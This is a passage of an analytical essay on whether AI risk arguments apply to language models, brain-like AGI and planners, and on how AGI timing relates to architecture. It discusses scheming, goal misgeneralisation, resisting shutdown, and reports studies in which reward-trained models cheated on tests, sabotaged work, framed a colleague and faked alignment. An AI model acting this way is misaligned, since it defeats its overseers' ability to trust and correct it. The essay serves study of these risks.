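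Heylighen also appeals to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. He argues that so many variables interact in the real world that no computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, so the paperclip-maximising AI of the usual story couldn't exist. But an AI wouldn't need the best possible plan to gain control. Stockfish wins at chess with approximations, even though no computer can evaluate every line of play.

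Heylighen's argument about relevance is harder to dismiss. He thinks language models cope with the frame problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and the values help them focus on what matters. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If Heylighen is right, language models are an exception, because their intelligence depends partly on their values. This is some reason to expect their goals to be more humanlike, and Byrnes gives a similar one when he credits imitation for their good behaviour. But an agent with humanlike goals could still have a use for resources.

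### Objectives that say the wrong thing

Another argument is that people will give an AI an objective that differs from what they want, and that a capable system will find ways to meet it that they don't want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food. In Yudkowsky's example, which Heylighen recounts, builders tell an AI to make people happy. It measures happiness by counting smiling faces, so it fills the universe with tiny smileys. Critics such as Bill Hibbard answered that such a mistake would hardly be a sign of intelligence. But the AI could know that smileys aren't happiness and would still make them if its objective were to produce as many smiling faces as possible.

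The argument requires a literal target that guides training or the search for plans. A planner with a fixed objective has one, and it affects every plan the system makes. Reward-trained agents and brain-like AGI have one in their reward function. Language models usually read an English request much as a person would, but the rewards that developers add later are literal targets, which a model can hit in unintended ways.

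A model can also game a task when no reward is involved. A comment on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* cites a paper on reasoning models by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean exploiting the reward during training. It uses "specification gaming" more broadly, to include any case where a system follows the literal wording of its task but defeats the purpose. Palisade claimed to have shown only specification gaming. A language model that has learned to game specifications could therefore exploit a badly worded instruction from an ordinary user.

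MIRI expects the AI to end up with a goal that nobody chose. It thinks developers are so far from being able to give an AI any exact goal that they couldn't even cause a disaster by choosing the wrong one. Byrnes, who expects a different paradigm, worries more about what programmers will write in the reward function. Both put the danger at around 90% or above, but this agreement is weaker evidence for a danger common to all paradigms than it may seem, because each has in mind the failure that best fits the kind of AI they expect.

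### Goals that training didn't intend

Training shapes what a system does, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a video game always puts the prize at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that has learned to go right will score as well as one that has learned to get the prize. But if somebody moves the prize, the first agent will still go right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

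MIRI compares training an AI with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition before anyone could manufacture junk food. MIRI admits that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but says that both tend to find simple, barely adequate solutions first and build on them. It expects an AI's goals to diverge from what it was trained for in a similar way once the AI is intelligent enough to have new options.

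This argument applies to any system that learns its goals, including language models. Training a model to be honest might make it honest in all situations, or only in those that resemble its training. But a slightly wrong goal may be much closer to what people want in a system built from human writing than in one that learned from a score.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that goal misgeneralisation is a narrower problem for brain-like AGI than people familiar with language models suppose. Developers normally train a language model before releasing it, so it may meet a new situation with nothing to correct it. A brain-like AGI would keep learning from its rewards, so a new situation would stop being new as soon as the AI acted in it. The exceptions he sees are actions the AI couldn't undo and experiences it might deliberately avoid because they would change its goals, as people avoid an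 addictive drug because they don't want to start wanting it. He doesn't expect misgeneralisation to cancel out a bad reward function, and thinks it would usually make things worse.

A planner with a hand-written objective avoids this problem because the objective isn't learned, but the planner's learned parts can still fail. If a neural network estimates how well a plan meets the objective, its estimate may be badly wrong for a plan unlike any it was trained on.

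### Behaving well to gain power later

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer must want something that extends beyond the current task, understand that people are training or testing it, and expect good behaviour to bring it more freedom or protect its goals. It must also be good enough at hiding its motives.

MuZero can't scheme, because it doesn't know that it has programmers. A brain-like AGI could come to know this, and Byrnes expects it to scheme by default. A planner with a fixed objective has no need to protect that objective from training, because training doesn't change it. But if people might rewrite the objective or refuse to release the system after a bad test, the planner would have a reason to deceive the testers.

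Language models have the knowledge that scheming requires, since people write a great deal about AI training. To explain why they might still not scheme, Byrnes divides the behaviour a model learns from text into three kinds: sincerely nice, nice only until there is a chance to betray someone, and rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings mostly removes the last kind. It can't distinguish the first two, so their ratio stays the same. If sincere kindness is far more common than disguised treachery in internet text, it will also be far more common in the finished chatbot's behaviour.

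MIRI puts little trust in attempts to detect scheming in any modern system. It says that no part of the network is specifically for bad behaviour, because what looks like power-seeking in one setting is "good hustle" in another. Rejecting AIs whose thoughts look dangerous may teach the remaining ones to hide such thoughts. MIRI also warns that the first AIs to attempt deception will be bad at it, so people may conclude that deception isn't much of a threat. But clumsy attempts could also give people a warning while they still have time to respond.

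| Argument | What it requires | Language models | Reward-trained agents | Brain-like AGI | Planners with a fixed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A stable ranking of outcomes | Weakly | Varies | Mostly | Yes, by design |
| Instrumental convergence | A goal, a model of the wider world, and time to use resources | When they carry out long tasks | Not if they know only a game | Yes | If the task is long and the model includes people |
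| Badly specified objective | A literal target | In later training, or from a badly worded task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A different goal from the one intended | Learned goals | Yes | Yes | Yes, but in fewer situations | Only in learned parts |
| Scheming | A lasting goal, awareness of training or testing, and a reason to hide | Possible, but text may favour sincerity | Not without that awareness | Yes, by default | May deceive testers |

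### Arguments that began with language models

Dung and Mai don't directly address whether arguments about today's AI would hold for other kinds, but their comparison of safety methods helps to answer this. They judged, on theoretical grounds, which of seven conditions could make each of seven safety methods fail. They call their analysis exploratory.

Some of the conditions are problems for almost any system that learns from imperfect feedback. If people rate an AI's answers but can't tell which are true, they will sometimes reward answers that merely look true. This would be just as much of a problem if people rated the business plans of a brain-like AGI, because it doesn't depend on the AI having learned from text. It wouldn't arise in chess, because the rules determine who has won.

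Bad generalisation from training is similarly widespread. Dung and Mai found that it could defeat six of the seven methods, including training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. The exception was Bengio's Scientist AI, which tries to remove the AI's goals instead of improving them. Deception during training isn't specific to language models either, but it requires planning and awareness as well as learned goals and imperfect feedback.

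Emergent misalignment seems more specific to language models. In an experiment that Dung and Mai describe, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects. Later work traced this to "evil" characters that the models had apparently learned from text. Dung and Mai see no particular reason to expect the same in a system that never went through this kind of training.

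Christiano guessed in 2016 that an AGI based on new ideas would share some of the difficulties of prosaic AGI, and this comparison supports his guess. A new paradigm would probably still have to learn from feedback that people can't make perfect. The main way to avoid these problems is to build a system without learned goals, such as Scientist AI. But Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt developers to use something else. They also leave open whether goals might emerge by themselves in a sufficiently capable system.

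### Why a shared argument need not mean equal danger

An argument can hold for two kinds of AI even if one is much more dangerous than the other. Instrumental convergence, for example, explains why an AI with a bad goal might resist shutdown, but it doesn't establish how often training produces a bad goal or how often people would notice in time.

The same argument for danger can apply to two kinds of AI even when one is far more dangerous, because safeguards that work on one may not work on the other. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is 10%. Now suppose that three independent safeguards protect people from a language model with a bad goal, and each fails 10% of the time. The chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If only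 one of them works on the paradigm that replaces language models, the chance of failure is 10%, which makes the new system a hundred times more dangerous.

The arguments also share premises, so one can't treat them as independent chances of disaster. If five independent problems each had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would is about 67%. If all five depended on the same premise, and that premise had a 20% chance of being true, the total could be no more than 20%. Byrnes makes a similar point about an essay by Soares that presents many separate routes to disaster. He agrees with Soares that alignment is hard, but says the routes are less separate than they look, since several of them assume it.

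MIRI emphasises that people must align a superintelligence on the first critical try. That holds for any paradigm, but how much they could learn beforehand would differ. A language model that understands deception before it can deceive well gives developers something to study. If a new paradigm went from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, as Byrnes expects, developers would have much less to learn from.

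Danger estimates that are all very high can't differ by much. If the danger is above 90% both for language models and for whatever replaces them, the two estimates are less than 10 percentage points apart. In the invented example from earlier, the new paradigm's share of late arrivals was 67.7 points higher than its share of early ones, so the danger of late AGI could be at most 6.8 points higher than that of early AGI. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI can therefore largely ignore the link between date and danger, even if she thinks that language models and brain-like AGI have little in common. She might still care which one arrives first, because the chance of survival is ten times as high when the danger is 90% as when it is 99%.

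In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes describes a larger group of worried people who put the danger at roughly 5% to 50%. Within that range, the danger could easily be 10% for one paradigm and 40% for another. Someone in this group could accept that all five arguments apply in some form to every kind of AI and still change her estimate a great deal depending on when AGI arrives.

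## Whether the arrival date shows which kind of AI came first

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (August 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth claimed that people in his field paid too much attention to when AGI would arrive. He estimated that developers could build, test and release the best alignment idea of the day within about 18 months. Unless AGI was closer than that, he argued, researchers should keep looking for better ideas, and whether they had ten years or a hundred made little difference to what they should work on.

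Daniel Paleka replied in the comments that the date does matter to researchers, because it correlates strongly with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones. People who learn to interpret the inside of a transformer may find that their methods fail on anything else. Wentworth agreed that the architecture was highly relevant, but called it a separate question. He thought most people who estimate dates would do more good by asking directly which architecture will get there first. (Thane Ruthenis warned that anyone who gathered good evidence on this would also be giving the AI industry tips on what to build.)

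Adam Jermyn then defended the date as a clue to which kind of AI would come first. He expected AGI to look like deep learning and transformers if it was close, but thought an architecture nobody had yet invented might have time to get there first if AGI was further off. Wentworth accepted the correlation but thought Jermyn had the causation backwards, since the architecture that succeeds determines when AGI arrives.

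Jermyn answered with a thought experiment in which humanity permanently loses the ability to make computer chips tomorrow. He would then expect AGI much later, for reasons that have nothing to do with which architecture works best. But he would also think deep learning less likely to produce the first AGI, because the delay would give researchers time to discover designs that are more efficient in theory but far from practical today.

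Wentworth is right that an observer who already knows about the chip shortage learns less from the arrival year, because the shortage explains much of both the delay and the change of architecture. But time also has a causal role in Jermyn's example, because theorists need time to find a new design. A forecaster can therefore have good reasons to expect a late AGI that don't come from her views about architectures, and she can use them to help predict which architecture will win. How much they help depends on what she thinks will cause the delay.

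### Why an early AGI would probably be a language model

People who expect AGI soon do so mostly because of language models. One of Byrnes's readers told him in 2025 that the success of these models was the only reason anyone had very short timelines. The reader said that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. If language models fizzled out, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years.

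Another reader thought there was around a 20% chance of AGI within a decade even if progress fizzled, mainly because computing power had become so cheap. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ operations, cost around $200,000 at the time. The reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years, when many more people could afford to try unusual ideas at that scale.

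The arrival date and the paradigm are strongly linked even if a new paradigm has a 20% chance of reaching AGI within ten years when language models can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language models have a 50% chance of being able to reach AGI. If they can, they get there first, with an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If they can't, a new paradigm eventually gets there, with a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Out of 1,000 futures, AGI arrives within ten years in 500, and it is a language model in 400 of those. It arrives later in the other 500, and it is a language model in only 100 of them.

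This result depends mostly on the 20% figure. If a new paradigm could arrive nearly as fast as an AGI built from language models, the arrival date would be much weaker evidence of which kind of AI came first.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new AI paradigm could arrive quite soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for things without a natural lifespan. Under this rule, a book that has been in print for fifty years will probably stay in print for about another fifty. Alexander applies it to the wait between major advances in AI. He was writing nine years after the transformer, so he expects to wait about nine more for something equally revolutionary.

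The rule follows from assuming that we could be at any point in the wait with equal probability. If n years have passed and m remain, the fraction that has passed is n / (n + m), and we treat every value of that fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the advance comes within the next m years is then

P(wait ≤ m) = m / (n + m)

This probability equals one half when m = n, so the median wait is nine years. It equals one quarter when m = n/3, so there is a 25% chance of another advance like the transformer within three years. Alexander does the same calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The median wait for an advance of that size is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. He points out that people who believe in language models already expect to wait about three to five years for AGI.

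The formula also gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance like the transformer will take more than 27 years to arrive, and the same chance that the next one like deep learning will take more than 48.

If we apply Alexander's rule to the invented example, the chance that a new paradigm arrives within ten years rises from 20% to 38% for an advance like deep learning (10/26) and to 53% for one like the transformer (10/19). The figure for language models stays at 80%.

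| Source of the estimate for a new paradigm | Chance that it arrives within ten years, if language models can't reach AGI | Chance that an AGI within ten years is a language model | Chance that a later AGI is a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's reader | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Lindy's law, counting from deep learning | 38% | 68% | 25% |
| Lindy's law, counting from the transformer | 53% | 60% | 30% |

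The gap between the last two columns falls from 60 percentage points in the top row to about 30 in the bottom row. If the danger is 10% for language models and 40% for the new paradigm, as in the earlier example, a late AGI is 18 points more dangerous than an early one in the top row and 9 points more dangerous in the bottom row. Switching from one rough way of guessing the same number to the other therefore halves the date's effect on the danger.

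The table favors Alexander's argument because it counts the discovery of a new paradigm as the arrival of AGI. He has a reason to expect a short gap between the two, because he says developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the chips. If a new paradigm still took five years to develop into AGI, it would have to be discovered within the next five for AGI to arrive within ten, and the 53% would fall to 36%.

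### Which advances to count

The rule can be tested on Alexander's own list of advances. In 1976, nine years had passed since the multilayer perceptron (the first network with several layers), as long as had passed since the transformer when he wrote. The rule would have given a median wait of nine more years for the next advance on his list, deep learning, which actually took another 34. In 2009 it would have given a median of 42 years, and deep learning came the year after. These years are hand-picked, and both outcomes are possible under the rule, which gives a 21% chance of a wait as long as the one from 1976 and a 2% chance of one as short as the one from 2009. But the rule is a way of guessing when we know almost nothing, and it shouldn't outweigh real evidence about how research is going.

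The answer also depends on which advances count. Alexander's list includes the reasoning models of 2024, and counting from those gives an 83% chance of another advance as large within ten years. But reasoning models are still language models, so an advance of that size wouldn't be a new paradigm. Deep learning is probably the better comparison for an advance that would replace the leading approach, since it replaced the hand-built systems before it. The transformer changed the design of neural networks but not the basic way they learn.

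His list also contains only steps that led to today's chatbots. It leaves out expert systems, which were built from hand-written rules and which companies bought eagerly in the 1980s, then mostly abandoned. Someone in 1985 might have correctly predicted that a big advance was near but been wrong about where it would lead. The next big advance could also fall short of AGI.

AGI may need several new ideas, too. Alignment researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous, very long search, and he thinks people have few of them so far. If he is right, we can't infer much about the wait for AGI from the wait for one advance, and the top row of the table may give too optimistic a picture of a new paradigm.

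Alexander considers the worry that each advance is harder to find than the last. He answers that fields usually gain researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate. He therefore treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. That is reasonable if more researchers means more people looking for new paradigms, which is less likely if nearly all the newcomers work on language models.

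Byrnes's estimate of "probably 5 to 25 years" falls between these positions. It covers only a new paradigm, because he doesn't expect language models to reach AGI as he defines it. If we spread the probability evenly between 2030 and 2050, about 30% falls before late 2036. To readers who find this too early, he points out that it took only five years to get from a world without language models, in 2018, to GPT-4. The next paradigm wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build huge data centres or train many engineers.

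For readers who think his estimate is too late, Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that has long carried an unclaimed million-dollar prize. The proof might turn out to be short and elegant, but that wouldn't have made it easy to find. Similarly, deep learning's main training algorithm dates from around 1970, but the method remained marginal for four decades before it came to dominate the field. Someone who counts from when an idea first appears will expect a much longer wait than Byrnes, who counts from 2018.

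### What laboratories would do if scaling stalled

Alexander has a second argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He thinks the leading laboratories ignore new paradigms because language models still improve as they get bigger. If that stopped, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried out proposals they already had. Progress would then resume at about the same speed.

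If this is right, the arrival date is almost no evidence of which paradigm produced the first AGI. AGI would arrive at roughly the same time whether language models became AGI themselves or a new paradigm replaced them just beforehand. In the invented example, the new paradigm would also have an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, and the first AGI would be as likely as not to be a language model at any date. Alexander wants to persuade people who dismiss AGI as distant, but his argument also undermines the idea that an early AGI must be a language model.

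Demski gives some evidence that laboratories can change course. He used to worry that they were too attached to their methods to innovate when returns diminished, but OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 changed his mind. He counts two big pivots in the language-model business, adding training on human ratings in 2022 and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards in 2024, and asks what the next four years might bring. An audience member at his live debate with Benson-Tilsen compared fixing language models' shortcomings one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. Demski answers that researchers trying to make AI more capable can try another idea whenever one fails, with no limit on the number of retries.

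But both pivots kept the transformer and started from a network trained to predict text. They are good evidence that laboratories will alter a language model when they need to, but weaker evidence that laboratories could replace one within months.

So a stall might well lead to a hybrid. Today's models stop learning when their developers release them, and many people think AGI would have to keep learning on the job. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's readers argued about whether a language model could do this. One thought the obstacle was mainly practical. Companies release new models every couple of months, and a customer whose copy had learned from its work would have to start again with each new version. If scaling faltered, companies would have more reason to solve this problem. Another reader, citing Byrnes, said a system has to learn continually from the start and that developers can't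 add this ability to an imitator later.

If the more optimistic reader is right, an AGI that arrived in 2038 might first have learned to imitate people and then spent years learning from its own experience. To judge how dangerous it was, someone would need to know how much of its behaviour still came from human text, and the date would be only a rough guide to that. Ten more years would probably mean more modifications, but not necessarily a system designed from scratch.

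Language models could also speed up the arrival of the paradigm that replaces them. Demski's case for short timelines only requires them to become good enough at AI research to speed up the search for whatever they lack, not to match people at everything. A new paradigm might then arrive in 2031 because language models had become so capable by 2029. In the futures where language models had made the most progress, an early date would therefore be weaker evidence that the first AGI was a language model.

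Byrnes expects language models to help with this search only as other software tools do. A comment on his forum page gives one reason for this view. Most AI research today is trial and error, and automated researchers might become superhuman at that without becoming good at anything else. They would make language models better and cheaper but would never find a different approach. Automation would then help language models more than other kinds of AI, so an early AGI would be even more likely to be a language model.

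### Language models in late 2026

There was little sign of a stall in 2026. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. In September, Epoch's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 166, on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

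None of this has changed Yann LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called them that at a conference in July, when he explained why he had left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. In October he told an audience in Seoul that prediction works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, but that most information about the real world is not. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he cited as evidence that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself under all conditions, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours.

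LeCun expects language models to do well at mathematics, so his position is compatible with Epoch's measurements. Most of his examples are physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, and an AI could do nearly all the intellectual work humans can without being able to do them. These examples matter more if the same weakness affects office work. Someone who runs a hospital or negotiates a merger also has to foresee the consequences of actions in situations that no text describes, and LeCun thinks language models can't do this reliably.

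*A Bear Case*, a set of predictions from early 2025, is harder to test. It forecasts continued improvement but holds that none of the known ways to improve AI is enough for AGI. A capability index that rises every year doesn't count against this view, because a model on its way to AGI and one that will improve indefinitely without getting there could produce the same graph for a long time. Success at long, unfamiliar projects with little training data would distinguish the two.

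Many researchers share at least some of this doubt. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could think this and still expect AGI to come from a language model with a better memory and a different kind of training, although people often quote the survey as a verdict on language models. The respondents also answered before the acceleration that Epoch measured, and some may have changed their minds since.

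The evidence that an early AGI would be a language model is stronger than the evidence that a late one would be a different kind of AI. Language models are improving quickly and no rival is close, so an AGI that arrived by 2030 would very probably be a language model or have one as its main component. There is much less evidence about 2045, because nobody can yet observe how fast language models will be improving by then. Whether a late AGI would be a different kind of AI also depends on why it was late.

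LeCun and Byrnes both expect something other than a language model to reach AGI, but they disagree sharply about the danger. Byrnes thinks that putting the chance of doom at 50% or less is wildly over-optimistic, while LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

### Why AGI might be late

Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2040. Language models may have stalled, which is what most people mean when they say a late AGI would come from a new paradigm. If so, their yearly chance of reaching AGI has fallen, and laboratories have moved money and people to other methods, which raises the chance that one of those gets there first. An AGI that arrives after this is probably not a language model, unless developers find a modification to language models that restarts their progress.

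AGI might also arrive late because a war or a long depression set back every kind of AI research. If the shock reduced every paradigm's chances in the same proportion, a late AGI would be just as likely to be a language model as an early one, as in the race model. But few real shocks would be so even. A depression that frightened investors would do more harm to a company that needs a new data centre than to a theorist who needs a few chips and a salary. Jermyn's chip shortage is an extreme case of such an uneven shock. Most general slowdowns would therefore favour methods that use little computing power, but less strongly than a stall in language models would.

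Governments could also cause the delay by banning only the largest training runs. The effect of such a ban would depend on how quickly developers learn to get more capability from less compute, although it appears to hold back only language models.

Earlier researchers estimated that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that those they didn't test account for less than another tenfold. MIT FutureTech, summarizing the same work in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explains that most of the gains came from innovations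 that help more as training runs get bigger. A cap on the size of training runs would take away much of this benefit, so it might slow progress in language models more than one would expect from counting chips alone.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes the same finding as moderate evidence that governments would achieve little by restricting research on algorithms but not computing power, because developers could keep making training more efficient just by scaling it up.

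Other estimates suggest that a cap would not hold language models back for long. Despite its title, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes cites three much lower estimates of algorithmic progress, at around three or four times a year.

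Suppose a language model could reach AGI with a training run 1,000 times larger than the law allows. If the computation required fell 20-fold each year, developers could do it legally after a little over two years. With a threefold yearly fall, they would need more than six years, and with a twofold fall, about ten. MIRI's 20-fold figure is probably too high here, because it measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. If everyone obeyed the cap, nobody would be far ahead, and there would be no larger model to copy from. Even a threefold yearly fall may be too fast if most past gains depended on growth in computing power.

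A cap's effect on the new paradigm is just as uncertain. Byrnes thinks that brain-like AGI would need only a few chips. If so, a cap wouldn't slow it. Alexander expects the laboratories to use their existing computing power for whatever replaces language models. If so, a cap would slow that too. A cap would therefore shift the odds towards a new paradigm most if Byrnes is right about computing power.

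These causes can differ greatly. Suppose again that language models start with a 12% chance of reaching AGI each year and a new paradigm starts with a 3% chance. The later rates below are invented.

| Cause of the delay | Yearly chance for language models | Yearly chance for a new paradigm | Chance that the first AGI is a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models stall and laboratories switch | 2% | 6% | 25% |
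| Everything slows in proportion | 4% | 1% | 80% |
| Governments ban only the largest training runs | 3% | 3% | 50% |

Suppose someone learns only that the first AGI arrived in 2045. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a stall caused the delay, a 30% chance that everything slowed down and a 20% chance that governments banned the largest training runs. Weighting the last column by these chances, she gets about a 47% chance that the AGI is a language model. That figure rises to 80% if she then learns that a long war held back every kind of research equally, or falls to 25% if she learns instead that language models stopped improving in 2029.

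## Whether reinforcement learning is making language models more like the agents in older arguments

If the first AGI is a language model, its danger will depend partly on how its developers trained it. Developers now rely more and more on reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. If this weakens the habits that the models picked up from human writing, they could become more like the ruthless, reward-driven agents of older arguments about AI, and the danger would rise without any change in the kind of AI being built.

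How this affects the link between AGI's arrival date and its danger depends on why developers use more reinforcement learning. Perhaps no language model can reach AGI without a lot of it. An AGI built in 2029 would then be quite unlike today's chatbots, and early AGI would lose much of its safety advantage, as it did earlier when we raised the danger of language models from 10% to 35%. Or perhaps a little reinforcement learning would be enough for AGI, but developers keep adding more every year to improve their products. Then only the later language models would be much more dangerous. If we put their danger at 10% before 2035 and 35% afterwards in the invented example, the danger of early AGI stays at 14.7% and that of late AGI rises from 35% to 39%. In that case, the date would matter even to someone who was certain that language models would reach AGI first.

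### How much reward training contributes

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes uses partly made-up numbers to show where a model's ability to write a hard mathematical proof comes from. A network with random weights would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a correct proof. After learning to predict text, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. Training on human or AI ratings raises this to 1%, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards raises it to 30%.

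A logarithmic scale counts every tenfold increase in the success rate equally. On that scale, text prediction contributes 47 tenfold increases, the ratings contribute one, and RL on verifiable rewards contributes about one and a half, since log₁₀(0.30 / 0.01) is 1.48. Their relative contributions are very different if we count percentage points instead.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Share of the gain, logarithmic scale | Share of the gain, percentage points |
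|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| Human or AI ratings | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| RL on verifiable rewards | 30% | 3.0% | 96.7% |

Both columns are correct. Text prediction rules out nearly all the nonsense, and the last stage turns a model that almost always fails into one that people would pay for. The logarithmic share also depends on the length of the answer. If the answer were a single word from a vocabulary of 100,000, the model would start with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, and with the same later figures text prediction would supply 45% of the gain. Byrnes can fairly reply that hard tasks usually need long answers.

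Byrnes returns to the subject in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. A network that predicts text gets a correction for every word, whereas RL may give it a single score for thousands of words of reasoning. He estimates that even if RL on verifiable rewards took half of training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model gains. He guesses that the actual share of compute is about 20%, a figure he took from a reader. Another reader asked why companies would spend so much on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that RL changes models only slightly but makes them much better at what the companies care about, and that the only cheaper way to get this improvement is to copy a model that already has the skill.

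Some researchers have found that a model without reward training can usually solve any problem its reward-trained version can, given a thousand or so attempts. Others claim that long reward training finds solutions the original model never would. Byrnes suspects that this second result comes mostly from compounding. Suppose a problem needs twenty correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If reward training raises the probability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time without having learned any new steps.

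The same arithmetic could apply to bad behaviour. Human writing contains every step of a long deception, so reinforcement learning could make a model much more likely to carry one out while adding almost nothing to what it knows. Byrnes says he can't work out from first principles how fast reinforcement learning dilutes a model's niceness. The shares in the table measure skill, so they don't help estimate this.

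There is also some doubt about how closely this training resembles the RL in older arguments. *RL in Name Only*, a critique of how researchers describe the method, points out that in the usual mathematical set-up, the situation the model faces is just the text it has written so far. Under such assumptions, the problem is so simple that it hardly needs RL methods. This set-up is a good fit for a model working through an algebra problem, but it fits an agent with tools less well, because files change and websites respond to what the agent does.

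### Success by any means

A verifiable reward depends on whether the task is judged to have succeeded, so a model that tampers with the test gets the same reward as one that repairs the program, unless somebody has made the test hard to tamper with. This is why Byrnes says the last stage of training selects for success by any means necessary. He expects it to favour niceness that lasts only until there is something to gain, at the expense of sincere niceness, whereas training on ratings leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. He bases this partly on his general argument about reward and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did.

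Byrnes thinks that in the last stage of training, developers trade away some of a model's good character for competence. Some of the early loss was avoidable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted to training models in faulty environments where cheating worked, and they can fix those faults. He doesn't know whether developers can ever gain competence without any such loss, because gathering resources and power would help with almost any task, even in a well-built environment.

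His view also predicts that a model misbehaving because of reward would calmly do whatever raises its score. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved differently when it threatened users with death in 2023. He calls this a very human kind of craziness, and says Sydney had no RL at all. If he is right, tests for spite or cruelty could easily miss bad behaviour caused by reward.

One of Byrnes's readers was less sure what to expect, because human writing includes sociopaths' notebooks and stories about aliens written to be strange, and reward might amplify and combine any of it. The result could be a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits, or an eager, humanlike agent with ruthless instincts that it would reject if it thought about them. Byrnes called this view very reasonable.

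### Whether learning to cheat spreads

There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) makes models cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which learned its reasoning through heavy RL, cheated substantially more. R1-Zero also skipped the fine-tuning on example answers that V3 received, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of RL.

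Researchers disagree more about whether a model that learns to cheat becomes worse in other ways. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about ways to cheat in the company's coding environments, then trained them there. The models learned to cheat, and on unrelated tests they then sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to go along with their training.

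Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with four models that anyone can download, two from the Olmo family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The programming tasks had three loopholes. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, but under most settings all four learned to use them anyway. In another, the researchers gave no hints but first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the loopholes. Only the two Olmo models then learned to cheat.

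The wider misbehaviour was uneven across tests. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's results on six tests, and the Olmo models that had read the invented documents and learned to cheat misbehaved between 5.7% and 12.8% of the time on average. The model with the highest average framed a colleague 65% of the time in the test that gave it the chance. That test accounts for about five sixths of the model's average, and the model misbehaved no more than 5.5% of the time on any of the others.

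Reward wasn't the only cause either. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised the misbehaviour score before any RL. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when the researchers closed the loopholes and trained it the same way.

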